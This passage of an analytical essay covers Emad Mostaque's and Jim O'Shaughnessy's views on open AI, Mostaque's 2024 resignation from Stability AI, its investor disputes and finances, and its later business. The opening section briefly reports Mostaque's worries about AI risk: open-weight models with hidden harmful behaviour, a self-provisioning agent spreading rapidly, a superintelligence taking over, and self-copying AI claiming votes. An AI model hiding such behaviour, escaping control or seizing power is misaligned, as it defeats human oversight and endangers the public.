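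There is no known direct reply from O'Shaughnessy to these warnings. The VettaFi conversation was nearly two years before *The Last Economy*, and neither he nor Nadig mentioned the pause letter in it. He may well have changed his mind about some of this since.

### Is openness enough?

In 2023 O'Shaughnessy expected wide access to transparent AI to lead to a better outcome. Mostaque still wants AI to be open, but no longer expects that to be enough. When Shapira asked what his p(doom) would be if everybody supported his plan, Mostaque found it hard to see it going below 30% or 40%, so by his own estimate the plan would remove less than half of the danger.

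Some of his worries come from openness itself. In late 2024 he said he was less concerned about a runaway AI from the big laboratories than from decentralised systems, because those could spread very quickly. He mentioned an early agent that could rent its own computing power. He also warned against open-weight models with secret training data, since a developer could hide harmful behaviour in them that nobody yet knew how to find reliably. These concerns seriously qualify the safety argument the two men had made for open models. They support publishing the data, but they are also a reason to be careful about releasing the most capable models at all.

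Mostaque's answer is a large network of open AI systems that work for individuals and governments. He compares it to Bitcoin, which an attacker can take over only by controlling about as much computing power as the rest of the network. Shapira objected that a superintelligent AI might find another way to take over. The objection seems right, because Bitcoin's defence protects a list of transactions against one kind of attack, and a hostile AI could choose from many. Mostaque more or less conceded that there was little anyone could do about such a system now. He also thought it was probably too late for a pause, since no government would agree to stop.

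Mostaque has since looked for protection in law as well. In *Common Wealth* (2026), which also sets out his economics, he argues that AI systems should never have the legal status of human beings, partly because a system that copied itself a million times might claim a million votes.

The two men still largely agree on everyday access. O'Shaughnessy's AI tutor on every child's tablet would fit easily into universal basic AI. He said in 2023 that pupils in Malawi using Stability AI's tutors were well ahead of those in ordinary classrooms, but admitted that nobody had yet done a formal study. A trial could compare pupils who had an open tutor with others who had a closed one or none. Researchers would need to follow incomes in places that adopt citizen-owned AI, and in similar places that do not, to find out whether openness also spreads wealth. Neither study could show whether openness protects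 anyone from an out-of-control AI.

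## Mostaque's departure in 2024 and what O'Shaughnessy said afterwards

Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024, about 18 months after the funding round that made the company famous. He said he was leaving to work against the concentration of power in AI. Reporters who spoke to his staff and investors described unpaid bills, departing researchers and a long campaign to remove him. O'Shaughnessy stayed on as chairman for another three months and said very little in public about these events.

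### The quarrel with Coatue and Lightspeed

The two lead investors began to doubt Mostaque within months of the October 2022 party. Mathews and Garfinkle report that Mostaque left home in his pyjamas one day that December, that even his wife was not sure where he had gone, and that employees had to make excuses to investors who wanted to speak to him. He later said he goes "off the grid" for a few days each quarter because he has Asperger's. By the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability AI's board, had told the company it should hire a new chief executive.

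The investors also wanted Mostaque to raise more money. Several firms looked at the company, but he never raised the large round he hoped for. A former employee said he kept promising that the data room, the confidential documents investors review before investing, would be ready in two weeks. Mostaque replied that existing and strategic investors who asked for access got it, and that others did not because he had never formally begun fundraising. Lightspeed then told management that the company's cash position had surprised it and that some recent figures did not match earlier ones.

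Both firms gave up their places in the boardroom in autumn 2023. Coatue left on 5 October, apparently because the chipmaker Intel was investing in Stability AI and Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. On 24 October, Coatue wrote to Stability AI's management, demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company look for a buyer. Bergen and Metz (2023) report in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* that the company approached at least two other AI firms, Cohere and Jasper. A spokesperson denied that Stability AI was trying to sell itself and called Mostaque's leadership "instrumental" to its success.

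Coatue's letter also asked what the company paid Mostaque, his wife Zehra Qureshi, and two other executives, Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge. Mostaque answered that the board had always approved such payments. That answer was reasonable for the period when Coatue had its own director, Viswanath. After Viswanath left, according to one of Mathews and Garfinkle's sources, the board consisted of O'Shaughnessy and three of the people whose pay Coatue was asking about: Mostaque, O'Donoghue and Trowbridge.

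Coatue could not force Mostaque out because he held a majority of the votes. Joseph Jacks, another investor, defended him and accused Coatue and Lightspeed of trying to kick a visionary out of his own company.

### The resignation

Some senior staff had already left by then. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran Stability AI's audio model, left in 2023 because he objected to the company's approach to copyright. VentureBeat reported that several top researchers resigned in the third week of March 2024. They included the core team behind Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, which summarises an investigation by Forbes. Some of that team went on to found Black Forest Labs, which released open-weight image models that August.

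Mostaque followed at the end of the same week. Stability AI announced that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board "to pursue decentralized AI". The board appointed Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, as interim co-chief executives while it looked for a permanent chief executive.

Sources differ on the day Mostaque resigned. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) and SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) report that the company posted its notice late on Friday 22 March. Mathews and Garfinkle date the resignation to Saturday 23 March. The notice gives the time only as "earlier today". Time zones may explain the difference. London was four hours ahead of New York that week, so anything posted after 8 p.m.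 on Friday in New York appeared on Saturday in London.

### Why did he leave?

Maginative's *Stability AI's CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns* quotes a series of posts on X in which Mostaque explained his resignation. He wrote that nobody can beat centralised AI with more centralised AI, and that he was stepping down to fix the concentration of power "at Stability & elsewhere". According to The Decoder, he also said that his shares gave him too much power over the company, and called for "more transparent and distributed governance in AI".

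Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor quoted in NYU's *Stability AI CEO steps down 'to fix concentration of power in AI'*, thought Mostaque's real concern might be that the most popular models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, are closed. This explanation fits only part of what Mostaque wrote, since Stability AI's models were open and he still thought one person controlled too much of the company.

He had a point, since Coatue had just discovered that nobody could remove him. But resigning did not require Mostaque to give up any shares, and he told Mathews and Garfinkle afterwards that he had majority control. He could have shared power earlier without leaving, for instance by agreeing to Coatue's request that non-executive directors approve executives' bonuses. Control seems to have changed only in June, when the company took money from a new group of investors. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Sean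 Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024) describes that deal as bringing "new leadership and control".

The other explanation for Mostaque's departure is the company's finances. In October 2023 the company forecast costs of $153 million for the year, including $99 million for computing, against income of $11 million. Its cash had fallen below $4 million, and it had not paid millions of dollars in cloud bills. Bergen and Metz put Intel's rescue at just under $50 million, while Forbes's sources said $20 million.

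Mostaque was more hopeful in public. In November 2023 he posted that monthly revenue had been $1.2 million in August and would reach $3 million in November, then deleted the post. At that rate, the company would have taken in about $9 million in the first quarter of 2024. It reportedly took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*.

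Mostaque's replies to the criticism are partly convincing. He pointed out that hardly any two-year-old company had built leading models for so many kinds of media, and that OpenAI had needed seven years and more than a billion dollars. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder, sued him in 2023, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling his stake before the big funding round. Mostaque denied the claims. When Bloomberg asked about his resignation, he joked that he had gone back to being a secret agent. Several people said he had once claimed to have been one.

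But Mostaque also admitted mistakes in managing the team, said that the company had only begun to focus on revenue in late 2023, and called himself "a bit of a weird CEO that folk didn't like". He told Mathews and Garfinkle that there were better people than him to expand a business and that he had spent a month thinking about leaving.

The two explanations are compatible. Mostaque had been warning about a few companies controlling AI since at least 2022, and he has worked on decentralised AI ever since, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. But the timing of his departure probably had more to do with money. His votes protected him from dismissal, but Stability still had to pay its cloud bills, and his largest investors had already asked him to leave.

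### O'Shaughnessy's statement and his exit

In the company's announcement, O'Shaughnessy thanked Mostaque for his "relentless commitment to Stability AI and the open source movement". He expressed full confidence in Wong and Laforte and said the company would emerge stronger. He did not mention the investors' campaign, the shortage of cash, the researchers who had just left or Mostaque's voting control, and he did not respond to Mostaque's argument about centralised power. He spoke of "developing and commercializing" products but did not promise that future models would be open. The announcement ended with a general commitment to open AI.

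O'Shaughnessy's silence is poor evidence of what he thought, because a chairman whose company needs new investors has reasons to be brief. He sat on the board throughout the quarrel and was better placed than most to judge whether Coatue's complaints were fair.

O'Shaughnessy's term as chairman ended on 25 June 2024, after about 21 months. Stability AI (2024) called him "Retiring Chairman" when it announced a new investment that day. Sean Parker, the former president of Facebook, replaced him, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. O'Shaughnessy said he was "very impressed" by the new leaders and would remain an investor. Parker promised to keep developing open-weight models.

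O'Shaughnessy Ventures invested in that deal, which is better evidence of his confidence than the compliments. He may also have wanted to protect his existing stake, since The Information called the deal a bailout that would probably shrink existing investors' stakes. His firm was not among the backers Stability AI named in August 2026. He may have sold his stake, or the company may have left out smaller investors.

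### What he has said since

The board statement is O'Shaughnessy's only known public comment on Mostaque's resignation. He discussed Stability AI at some length in an interview that Ritholtz published in May 2024, but didn't name Mostaque. They may have recorded it before the resignation, because O'Shaughnessy said he was watching *Masters of the Air*, a television series that ran from January to mid-March. Although he wanted open models to exist, he said in the same interview that he used OpenAI's products and other commercial models.

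O'Shaughnessy seems to have stayed interested in AI that people control themselves. The chapter list for a later podcast interview, Garfield's *Jim O'Shaughnessy on Creativity, Crisis, and Trust as The Fabric of Society*, includes one on using AI, "especially local" AI, to notice one's own mistakes sooner. Running AI locally normally requires an open-weight model.

O'Shaughnessy gave a fuller account of his recent views on 5 February 2026 in *The Last Human Chief Of Staff*, the 300th episode of *Infinite Loops*. His guest was his chief of staff, Jean-Marc Daecius. O'Shaughnessy calls his company "AI first", meaning that AI should do any work it can. Daecius would like AI to read his email and rearrange his to-do list around his meetings, and he expects to be the last human in his post. O'Shaughnessy said AI had helped him do ten years' worth of research for a thriller in nine months. He writes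 the book by hand, then asks an AI how bad the draft is.

In 2023 he had argued that AI would free office workers for more interesting work, and his own company is a good example. When he asked Daecius to write a proposal for a new tool, Daecius spent the weekend building a working version instead, and the company now uses it almost every day. But he has no outside investors, so he is under less pressure than most employers to use the time saved to cut payroll.

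O'Shaughnessy still expects "a tsunami of slop" from AI, along with some masterpieces. He dismissed much of the hostility to AI in the arts as a moral panic, like the one he remembers over pocket calculators, and said people should judge a book or film by its effect on them, not by how it was made. This is a fair reply to critics who think using AI is cheating, but it doesn't address the objection of people like Newton-Rex to how developers treat the work they train on.

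O'Shaughnessy came closest to his old case for openness when Daecius described the damage that single-crop fields do to soil. He replied that monocultures are bad among people too, and gave the example of Mao's campaign to kill China's sparrows, which let insects destroy the crops. He also spoke of his own "fierce anti-authoritarianism", which was behind his 2022 worry about a panopticon as well. His objection to monocultures supports having many AI developers, but these could be competing closed companies. The products the two men praised, such as Tesla's self-driving software, are closed.

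### Is closed AI a bad business?

The notes to episode 128 include the heading "Why closed AI is a bad business model" but give no reasons. The argument was probably based on O'Shaughnessy's expectation that companies would pay for private models built on a free general model.

Stability AI under Mostaque is poor evidence for this. It had more than 150 million downloads by March 2024, but its forecast income for 2023 was only about seven cents per download. The Decoder reports that negotiations with Samsung, Snap and Canva, the sort of large customers O'Shaughnessy had in mind, all failed. In June 2024 the new investors put in about $80 million, according to Verdict. They also persuaded cloud providers and other suppliers to forgive about $100 million in debt and $300 million in future commitments, Complete Music Update (2024) reports. Without that agreement, the new money would not have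 covered the existing debts.

Bad management explains some of this, but open weights also create a problem that a better manager would have faced. The developer pays for the training, but once the weights are out, any company can run the model for customers, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. The owner of a closed model can charge more than that and use the difference to pay for training the next model. O'Shaughnessy's comparison with Red Hat doesn't account for this, because Red Hat shared the cost of its software with many other companies, while Stability AI had to pay nearly all the cost of its models itself.

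The company has since changed how it charges. Its model weights are still available, and under the community licence introduced in July 2024 they are free for individuals and for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue, while larger businesses must pay. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was concentrating on licences and on access to its models through its own service. Akkaraju said it had no debt and "triple digit growth", but would not disclose the revenue. If quarterly sales had doubled from less than $5 million, they would still be below $10 million.

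In August 2026 Stability AI raised another $76 million, bringing the total under Akkaraju to $232 million. The new investors included the games company Electronic Arts and the three largest music companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. Coatue invested again, and its co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board. The company now sells tools and services to people who make music, games and films. It still releases some open-weight models, such as Stable Audio 3.0, which it trained entirely on licensed music.

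This is much closer to the business O'Shaughnessy described in January 2023 than anything Stability AI managed while he was chairman. But it is less neutral than the "Switzerland" he wanted, because Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner are partners as well as shareholders. Their support is also weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no stake in Stability AI would be.

Closed AI has found many paying customers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies take in more in a day than Stability AI has raised since June 2024. Their models do far more than make pictures, so Midjourney is a fairer comparison with Stability AI. Midjourney sold subscriptions to a closed image generator. In August 2022, two months before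 O'Shaughnessy and Mostaque recorded their conversation, its founder, David Holz, said it was already profitable.

OpenAI and Anthropic could still turn out to be bad investments despite their revenue, because they spend huge sums on computing. But if the claim was that customers would not pay for closed models, it was wrong. Open weights may still suit a company that earns its money from something else, such as custom work for studios. It is hard to judge from outside whether Stability AI has become such a company, because it announces how much it raises but not how much it earns.
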